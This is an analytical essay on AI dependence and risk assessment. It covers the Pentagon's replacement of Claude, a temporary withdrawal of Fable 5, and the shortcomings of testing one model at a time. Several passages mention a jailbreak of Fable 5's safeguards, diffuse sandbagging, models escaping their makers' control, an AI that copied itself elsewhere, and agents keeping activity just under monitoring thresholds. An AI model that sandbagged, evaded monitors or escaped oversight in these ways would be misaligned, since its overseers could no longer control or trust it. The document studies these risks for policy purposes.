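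Officials and contractors disagreed about how hard this would be. Michael predicted on 17 March, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*, that disruption would be "minimal", because people worked with the leading models in very similar ways. The Pentagon had already installed OpenAI's models, and Google's were next. On the same day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

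They were partly describing different tasks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine reported that it takes minutes. But a replacement must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and automated procedures, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Staff who had made their own agents to search large amounts of data would lose them.

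People had also learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones. A new model could therefore be more dangerous at first even if it was just as accurate. If Claude and its replacement each make 10 mistakes in 100 briefs, and experienced staff catch 8 of Claude's but only 4 of the new model's, then 6 mistakes reach a commander instead of 2.

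In some offices, people took over Claude's work. One official told Reuters that staff were now searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. They were slower but could still do it, which suggests that they had kept the skills they had before AI, at least for these tasks and after less than two years of use.

Both deadlines had passed by 10 September. Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, including all of the Maven work "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

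However, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. If much of this work ran through Maven, as several of them said, their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and Michael had an obvious reason to report success. He may have counted a system as moved once its replacement was running, even if some people kept using the old one. If the BBC's sources are right, the Pentagon stopped using Claude between 213 and 220 days after Trump's order.

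### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including some of its competitors', could do the same.

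At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. aicentral reports in *Grounded* that by 9:59 pm, software that called either model received an error message directing it to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

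Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) explains that his letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and relied on a power the Commerce Department had never used. It is doubtful that the department had that power over AI models. Lawyers at Mayer Brown point out in a Mondaq (2026) article that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

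Anthropic disagreed with the order but negotiated instead of challenging it in court. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, the company also agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity.

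The most serious claim of harm came from Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers. It sued the government on 23 June. Legion described Fable 5 as "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and the harm from losing it as "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

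Legion was the plaintiff asking a court to block the order, so it had good reason to describe the harm as severe. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so the company almost certainly still knew how to work without it, and it could still use Opus 4.8. Every other customer had lost Fable 5 too, so Legion lost ground only to competitors that used other companies' best models. Losing that advantage could matter in a fast-moving market, but Legion could still operate.

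Other complaints were smaller. Many subscribers had upgraded to try Fable 5, and VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* describes Americans still waiting for refunds. Customers in the European Union had more success, because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days. Developers in India had only begun to experiment with the model, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Ashish Tandon, who founded the software company Indusface, concluded that customers could no longer assume the best technology would stay available to anyone who paid for it. None of these complaints came from a hospital or bank that had to stop working.

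### Hours and months

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 27 February 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Who had to act | The users | The supplier |
| Time in use before the order | More than a year | Three days |
| Time until use ended | About seven months | Less than five hours |
| Replacement | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Claude Opus 4.8 or other companies' models |
| Afterwards | An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban | Access returned after 19 days |

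Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had ever released to the public, but it was withdrawn in one evening. The Claude models that developers had first built into Maven were older and weaker, yet their position in the system meant that removing them took months after the president ordered it. This supports the embedded-power picture's claim that ability and position are different sources of power.

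But the contrast in speed exaggerates the difference. Trump gave the Pentagon six months, and nobody tried to make it stop using Claude in an evening. If Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to remove Claude immediately, Palantir could probably have disconnected it within a day, and commanders would have discovered in the middle of a war what they could not do without it. The seven months therefore reflect both how much disruption the Pentagon's leaders would accept and how long the technical work took.

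The June order left all of Anthropic's other models running, and most users of Fable 5 could go back to what they had used the week before. An order to disable every Claude model at once, including those that companies had built into their products over several years, would have been a fairer test of what happens when embedded systems disappear in hours.

The June order is also evidence about the single-agent picture, because it shows that a government could stop one of the most capable models in the world by sending its maker a letter. This worked because Anthropic was willing to obey and controlled the computers that ran the model. Neither condition would hold for an AI like Agent-4, which had already copied itself elsewhere. Fable 5 made no known attempt to resist, so the episode does not show what a government could do against a system that did.

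The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic less bargaining power than the government-office example might suggest. Anthropic's two conditions may have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, but the Pentagon's leaders objected to a supplier setting conditions at all. They had several competitors to turn to, and they left despite the disruption. One of Anthropic's conditions partly survived because a public backlash led OpenAI to add limits on surveillance to its own agreement, not because the Pentagon needed Claude.

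The Pentagon changed suppliers and kept using AI. Michael said he wanted all the leading models on the same terms, to have a backup if one failed. He later said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. The BBC's sources said some military departments had been using OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. At a defence conference in September, one official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The Pentagon now depends less on any one company, but staff who must use AI for every piece of work will probably come to depend more on AI in general.

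That dependence could still grow much further. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government computers, where the official could not build agents or connect AI to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that most Pentagon staff were using AI in fairly limited ways when the Pentagon removed Claude. If agents come to handle their correspondence and long tasks, the Pentagon will have much more to rebuild the next time a supplier leaves.

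A supplier can also withdraw part of a model without announcing it. Michael had worried in March that a developer might secretly "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did this, but aicentral describes a safeguard in Fable 5 that worked similarly for a different purpose. It secretly gave weaker answers to users who asked for help developing frontier models. Developers discovered this within hours because Anthropic had mentioned it on page 13 of a 319-page document. The company apologised within two days and promised to tell users whenever it restricted an answer.

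### War, lawsuits and users who liked Claude

The Pentagon missed its original deadline by up to 39 days, and the BBC could not establish why. Difficulty removing Claude is only one possible reason.

Another explanation for the delay is the war with Iran, which started the day after Trump's order. Few armies would replace their intelligence software during a war if they could wait, even if the replacement were just as good. In peacetime the Pentagon might have finished sooner. But it could still have depended on Claude, since it needed Claude most when an interruption would have done the most harm. A hospital would face the same problem in an epidemic, and a tax office in the weeks before a filing deadline.

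The lawsuits gave officials less reason to hurry, because Anthropic might still win. In March, the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. On 27 August, the day of the original deadline, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in its challenge to broader government restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon confirmed the end of use ten days later. Michael said in September that the designation was still in force, so the lawsuits probably encouraged delay without requiring it.

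Many users also thought Claude was better. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was saying that people who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

This preference is different from lock-in, and one detail suggests that it mattered a lot. The BBC reports that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's Mythos models during the dispute. Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April, after Trump's order, so these employees took up a new product from a supplier they had been ordered to leave. They cannot have done so because of old procedures built around it.

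The deadline probably lengthened the process as well, since offices given six months to do something tend to take six months. Michael's estimate that the work was 90 per cent complete on day 195 implied about 22 more days at a steady pace, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had finished 25 days later. His figure was rough, but nothing in it suggests that the last systems were unusually hard to move.

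Even so, some of the delay came from how people had built Claude into their work. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven whatever the courts decided, and every replacement had to pass security reviews. Kahn told the BBC that the time it took showed such systems are "not just plug and play". Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how many of the 220 days were due to each cause.

The most pessimistic forecasts were wrong, at least for the Pentagon as a whole. It finished removing Claude in about 60 per cent of the shortest time Saunders had given for certifying a new system. The removal was expensive and unpopular, but the Pentagon managed it during a war, with at least three large companies eager to take Anthropic's place. The Pentagon was therefore not locked in to Claude, though a smaller ministry with fewer suppliers and less money might have been.

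### Models that no supplier can switch off

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had begun their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). They warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

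The two chairmen made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want the United States to develop open models that can compete with China's on price and performance.

Some companies have already built Chinese models into their products. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, trained its own programming model on top of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company that uses Cursor may therefore depend on a Chinese model without having chosen one. To remove Kimi, Anysphere would have to choose another base model, repeat the training and check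 that the result still worked for its customers.

The best figure for how widely Americans use such models comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to whichever model a customer selects. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that in August open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of the tokens in OpenRouter's American requests. According to the House report, such figures could greatly understate total use, because they leave out companies that run the models on their own computers. The figures could also overstate the Chinese share, because they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a service like OpenRouter may be unusually interested in low prices.

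Nobody could withdraw these models as quickly as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Once a company has downloaded a model, neither its Chinese developer nor the American government can disable that copy remotely. The government would have to find the users without a list and make each of them replace the model, as the Pentagon's offices replaced Claude. This also limits what China gains from the dependence, because Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new versions but could not turn off the old ones in a crisis.

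The warning that removal would take years is plausible for the economy as a whole, though the chairmen were arguing for restrictions and had a reason to emphasise the dangers of waiting. A single company could switch much faster, and one that rents a Chinese model through OpenRouter can do so the same afternoon. The main drawback would be a higher bill, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A company that spends $100,000 a year on Chinese models could pay as much as $3 million for the same number of tokens.

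This cost recurs every year until a cheap alternative appears, unlike the government office's one-time cost of switching. Uren therefore thinks supporting American open-weight models is the chairmen's best idea. A good American alternative would help companies that choose models by price, but Anysphere would still have to retrain its programming model.

Uren finds the chairmen vague about the models' security risks. They warn that ordinary security checks might miss a problem, which is true of AI from any country. DoorDash told them that it treats everything the models produce as untrusted and uses several overlapping safeguards. These precautions may make the models safer to use, but they also make the models more work to replace, because engineers have to test the safeguards again with the next model.

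## How risk assessment changes

Under the single-agent picture, a risk assessor examines one model's dangerous abilities, the goals it has acquired, and whether its maker could contain it. Under the embedded-power picture, the assessor examines a system of institutions and asks what would happen to them if a model failed, disappeared or made the same mistake everywhere. No safety test of Claude, for example, would have shown that the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace it, because such tests examine only the model.

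### One model and its maker

Tomašev and colleagues observe that most safety methods assume a single powerful AI. Company policies largely do too. A typical policy describes dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do once a model has them. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its top executives and board can veto big advances in ability, but the company can rewrite the policy at any time, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

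Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how such an assessment works. One section covers misalignment, in which a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. If it is wrong about this, it expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes.

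The argument is mainly about models used inside Anthropic, because the company thinks misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them. That focus is reasonable if the worst danger is a model that escapes or corrupts AI research. But the assessment therefore has little to do with the hospitals and ministries that rely on the model. Anthropic does consider one slow harm, deliberate underperformance across many tasks, which it calls diffuse sandbagging.

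Anthropic's risk ratings have risen slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary on the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

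In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

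A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited ability can quickly become outdated. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model has dangerous goals (a 10 per cent chance), that safeguards fail to stop it (30 per cent, given those goals) and that it is capable enough to do the damage (1 per cent, given both). The overall chance is 0.03 per cent. If the next model is much more capable and the chance that it can do the damage rises to 50 per cent, the overall chance becomes 1.5 per cent, fifty times as high, even though the other two probabilities have not changed.

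### Deciding when a threshold has been met

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has crossed one. The company's February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could automate all of it.

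That objection became more important as the year went on. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Zvi quotes her as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

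Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, along with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, and decided that the model did not trigger its concerns about automated research. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed such acceleration from current ones. Zvi disputes the decision about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), because METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

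The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic's threshold applies to a speed-up that the company either observes or expects. But they show a weakness in testing models one at a time. Five models might each make a company's research 15 per cent faster. If the effects multiplied, the research would go about twice as fast (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01), even though no single model had a large effect.

METR has been moving away from testing single models. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found it more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to assess each model at release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial of this approach. It covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the danger that some might run outside the company's control. Such an assessment covers monitoring, staff and security as well as the model. It still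 covers only the companies that build AI, so it would leave out a bank or tax office that depends on those companies.

### Measuring dependence

Sienicki and Sienicki name three things that can keep delegation to AI reversible: people's right to make decisions, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. An assessor could measure all three, although no such measure is yet as well developed as METR's tests of AI ability.

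| Question | Possible measurement | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How many institutions rely on one supplier? | Trace each product to its model and data centre | Sales figures hide shared models |
| How long would replacement take? | Time from the decision to a working, approved substitute | Other institutions may need a substitute at the same time |
| Can people still do the work? | Switch the AI off for a day and count what gets done | Staff can prepare for a drill they expect |
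| Who can overrule a decision? | Add known mistakes and count how many staff correct | Staff may have the authority but no time to use it |

Risk assessors have to compare how long an institution needs to replace its AI with how long it can manage without it. A hospital that needs three weeks to replace its AI but can work on paper for only three days has a gap of 18 days. For a hospital that could work on paper for a month, the same three weeks would be only an inconvenience.

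Estimates for single institutions can also be too optimistic. Suppose one agency needs three months to change models with the help of a specialist team. If 40 agencies have to change at once and the country has ten such teams, the last agencies will finish after a year, even though three months was an accurate estimate for each agency changing alone.

Assessors can easily count the decisions that staff overrule, but the count alone doesn't show how many mistakes staff missed. If an AI decides 10,000 benefits claims and caseworkers overturn 100, they may have caught every mistake, or they may have caught only 100 out of 1,000. An assessor could tell the difference by adding 50 claims with known errors to the queue. Careful caseworkers might correct 45 of them, while people who approve nearly everything might correct five. The assessor would need to remove the test claims before anyone lost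 a payment.

### Signs of a patchwork

Patchwork AGI falls between the two kinds of assessment, because a group of agents has a dangerous level of ability that no single model has. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across enough kinds of work to count as general intelligence. Monitors would track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. A sudden improvement would be more worrying if the group were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

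Risk assessors would also watch how agents connect. Most partnerships in a market are probably brief, as when one agent hires another for a translation. If the same few hundred agents keep exchanging large amounts of information, they may be forming what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core". Finding one is harder than finding a clique in a human social network, because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted, and can act through other agents.

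These are sensible signs, though the comparison with single agents will become less useful as models improve. A thousand copies of a very capable model might fail the test because they can do nothing that one copy couldn't eventually do, yet they could do in a day what would take one copy years, so assessors also need to measure speed and scale. The signs also don't measure dependence. A network could pass every test of general intelligence before any government relied on it, and a government could already be using a far less capable one to run its payroll.

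### Five lenders

Many institutions that rely on one model can suffer a correlated failure, which an assessor could miss by checking each of them separately. Take five lenders, each of which wrongly refuses 2 per cent of creditworthy applicants of a certain kind, such as people who have recently moved from abroad. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same applicant is

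0.02^5 = 0.0000000032

or about 3 in a billion. If all five use the same model, the chance can be as high as 2 per cent, about six million times greater. It would be somewhat lower if the lenders gave the model different information or applied rules of their own.

Now suppose a million such people each apply to all five lenders. Each lender wrongly refuses 20,000 of them, which makes 100,000 wrongful refusals whether the lenders' errors are independent or come from a shared model. If the errors are independent, the refusals fall on about 96,000 people, nearly all of whom can borrow from another lender. If the lenders share a model, the refusals fall on the same 20,000 people, who can't borrow from any of the five. A regulator that audited the lenders one at a time would find a 2 per cent error rate at each of them in both cases.

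The number of different models matters more than the number of lenders. The table assumes that lenders with the same model make identical errors and that different models err independently.

| Different models among the five lenders | Chance that all five err | People refused everywhere, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00000032% | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.000016% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 8 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 400 |
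| 1 | 2% | 20,000 |

Each model that disappears from the market multiplies the risk by 50. But the figures in the upper rows depend on the assumption that different models make different mistakes, which recent studies give strong reasons to doubt.

### How alike models' errors are

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but nobody without an answer key could have known which one to trust. The vote may have done worse partly because it gave weak models the same weight as strong ones.

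Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini predicted the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula shows how little the extra models add. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size and an average correlation of r, their average forecast is as good as that of

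n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Even an unlimited supply of such models would be worth only 1.3. The contrast with people may be exaggerated, however, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. A surprising event also makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation comes from the questions.

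*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests whether two models share a weakness by comparing their errors with those of other models. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The researchers count how often both give the same wrong answer, then compare this with how often the other models' wrong answers to that question match. Agreement above that level suggests that the two models share a weakness, because a wrong answer that tempts models in general would make the others agree too.

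The difference matters to a lending regulator. If the lenders' models share a weakness, one lender could help by using a very different model. But an error in an applicant's credit file will probably mislead any model, as well as a human loan officer.

Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or underlying design. Suppose each of the five lenders uses an older model that wrongly refuses 4 per cent of applicants, and a tenth of those refusals are common to all five. Out of a million applicants, 4,000 would be wrongly refused by every lender. If newer models halved each lender's error rate to 2 per cent, but half of the remaining wrongful refusals were common to all five, that number would rise to 10,000.

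None of these studies tested loan decisions, so they don't show which row of the lenders' table is closest to reality, but they do make the top row hard to believe. If all five lenders shared only one in ten of their errors, 2,000 people in a million would be refused by every lender, more than with just two truly independent models.

### Harm without a threshold

A company can set a threshold for a model that helps people make weapons, but dependence on AI usually grows without any event that would prompt an assessor to act. Suppose a tax office tests each year how much work its staff could do without AI, and raises an alarm if the result is more than 5 per cent below the previous year's. If the result falls by 3 per cent every year, the office never raises the alarm, yet after twenty years the staff can do only 54 per cent of what they could at the start (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). Comparing each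 result with the first year's would trigger the alarm after two years. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching trends for a similar reason, since patchwork AGI may never have a clear moment of arrival.

Measurements also become less reliable once people or AI agents have a reason to influence them (Goodhart's law). Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by spreading out their transactions so that no burst triggers an automatic halt. They suggest keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. Institutions could manipulate measurements too. For example, a ministry that knew the date of its yearly drill could bring back retired staff for the day.

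Even an honest score may measure the wrong thing. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this point about its own field in November. A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail people who needed help. Similarly, an agency that overturned one in ten of its AI's decisions at random would appear to exercise independent judgement.

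### When a loss of influence becomes permanent

An assessor also has to judge whether people could undo a heavy dependence, since dependence isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way to get it back. Delegating a great deal to AI doesn't show that a loss is permanent, and neither does a long interruption of human control or a failure to recover by a certain date. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why recovery would remain impossible.

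Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is how much influence people have now, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The second is the probability that people will avoid permanently losing influence, given some hazardous process. The distinction is useful, although they don't offer a calibrated scale for current influence.

In one hypothetical country, AI makes nearly every tax decision, but the law requires a public vote on the arrangement every five years, a team of officials still practises the old procedures, and two other suppliers could take over. People there have little influence over daily decisions but a good chance of regaining it. In a second country, a minister signs every decision, but nobody on the staff could draft an alternative and no court can order one. The second country formally has more human control, but its loss of influence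 is much more likely to last.

This suggests that an assessor should look for the last remaining way to end dependence on the AI system. The danger is greatest when skills and alternative suppliers disappear together, for instance because the only people who understand the old system work for the company that replaced it. Even then, one ministry's inability to recover doesn't show that humanity can't, since other countries may have kept the necessary people and knowledge.

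### What each assessment misses

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk of a permanent, existential outcome into two parts:

total risk = risk through a civilisation-scale catastrophe + risk without one

The first part is the chance of such a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that people then fail to avoid a permanent loss. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent and people would avoid a permanent loss nine times out of ten, this part is 0.2 per cent. If the second part, the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe, is 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.5 per cent, and someone who studied only catastrophes would miss more than half of it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but leaving out the second part means assuming it is zero.

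Assessing models one at a time can miss harm that arises when several institutions use the same model. The model used by the five lenders might have no dangerous abilities, no hidden goals and excellent security, and it would still shut 20,000 people out of borrowing. Its developer might not know that all five lenders used it.

An assessment of how much institutions depend on AI can miss the danger from an unreleased model. A company might have an extremely capable model that it hasn't released. No hospital relies on it, no ministry would need to replace it, and no official has lost a skill because of it. Measures of dependence would therefore show no risk, even if the model were about to escape.

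Changes that reduce one risk can also increase the other. If the five lenders moved from one model to five, fewer people would be refused by every lender, but more developers would have to keep their models secure if the additional models were powerful. If all five lenders chose the most thoroughly tested model, there would be less danger from a badly made model but more from any mistake the tests had missed. An assessor with only one set of measurements would record either change as a simple improvement.

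## What oversight would have to do under each picture

A government that fears a runaway AI will want few powerful models, closely guarded and easy to switch off, while one that fears dependence on AI will want many suppliers and offices that can work without any of them. Most of the AI policies that politicians proposed in 2026 are suited to controlling a runaway AI. The most developed rules about dependence come from banking, where regulators were mainly worried about cloud computing.

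### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Congress has not passed it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and people could go to prison for up to 20 years.

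The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their development, supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

Matching human performance is a far lower standard than the one Genewein and colleagues use, and some existing models arguably meet it. A low standard makes sense to someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly once it reaches human level. But if the ban covered models already in use, the agency would have to remove them from thousands of organisations, a much larger task than the Pentagon's removal of Claude.

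The disempowerment test closely fits the single-agent picture because it requires an AI that could plan a takeover. It would not cover gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI planning one.

A pause would stop American developers from pulling further ahead, but offices could still reorganise their work around existing models. After a two-year pause, AI might be no more capable but much harder to remove. Foreign developers could also use the time to catch up, which is why Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls as well.

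### Testing before release

A less drastic policy is to test each model before its public release. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

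It soon became doubtful that the arrangement was voluntary. Ten days later, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that officials then began to choose which companies could use new models, a decision developers used to make. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

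The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret. According to three Axios sources cited in Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the reviews cover closed models but exempt open-source ones, and they restrict use of a new model by the developer's own employees for 30 days. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, says the public still doesn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

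Adam Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so the two pieces are not independent. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion by late June.

An article on the law and policy site Just Security defends the order for creating a government benchmark that a mandatory system would need to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but objects that the order isn't binding. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for legislation because the next president could easily undo executive measures, and because a company can now lose its main product under criteria the public has never seen.

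A 30-day review causes a fairly small delay. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 21 per cent in 30 days. But the review may come too late in the single-agent picture, where a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. In early November, Anthropic had still not released a model that it had finished training in July. The restriction on employees would help only if the review started before they had used the model heavily.

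A test of hacking skills could also miss a model that gained power by persuading officials. Exempting open models makes the review much less useful. If open models are six months behind, an ability the government restricts in January will be available for anyone to download in July.

Tests can't rule out every danger. Großmann cites a proof that no finite number of observations can certify that a system will behave well across an unlimited range of inputs. That result concerns the worst case, and testing still finds many problems. But Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards only after its release.

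### What the EU counts as systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has binding rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including open-weight ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

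All four concern what a model can do or might be used for. The Act does give some weight to position, because the European Commission can designate a model that took less computing to train if its impact is comparable. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Act also counts serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident.

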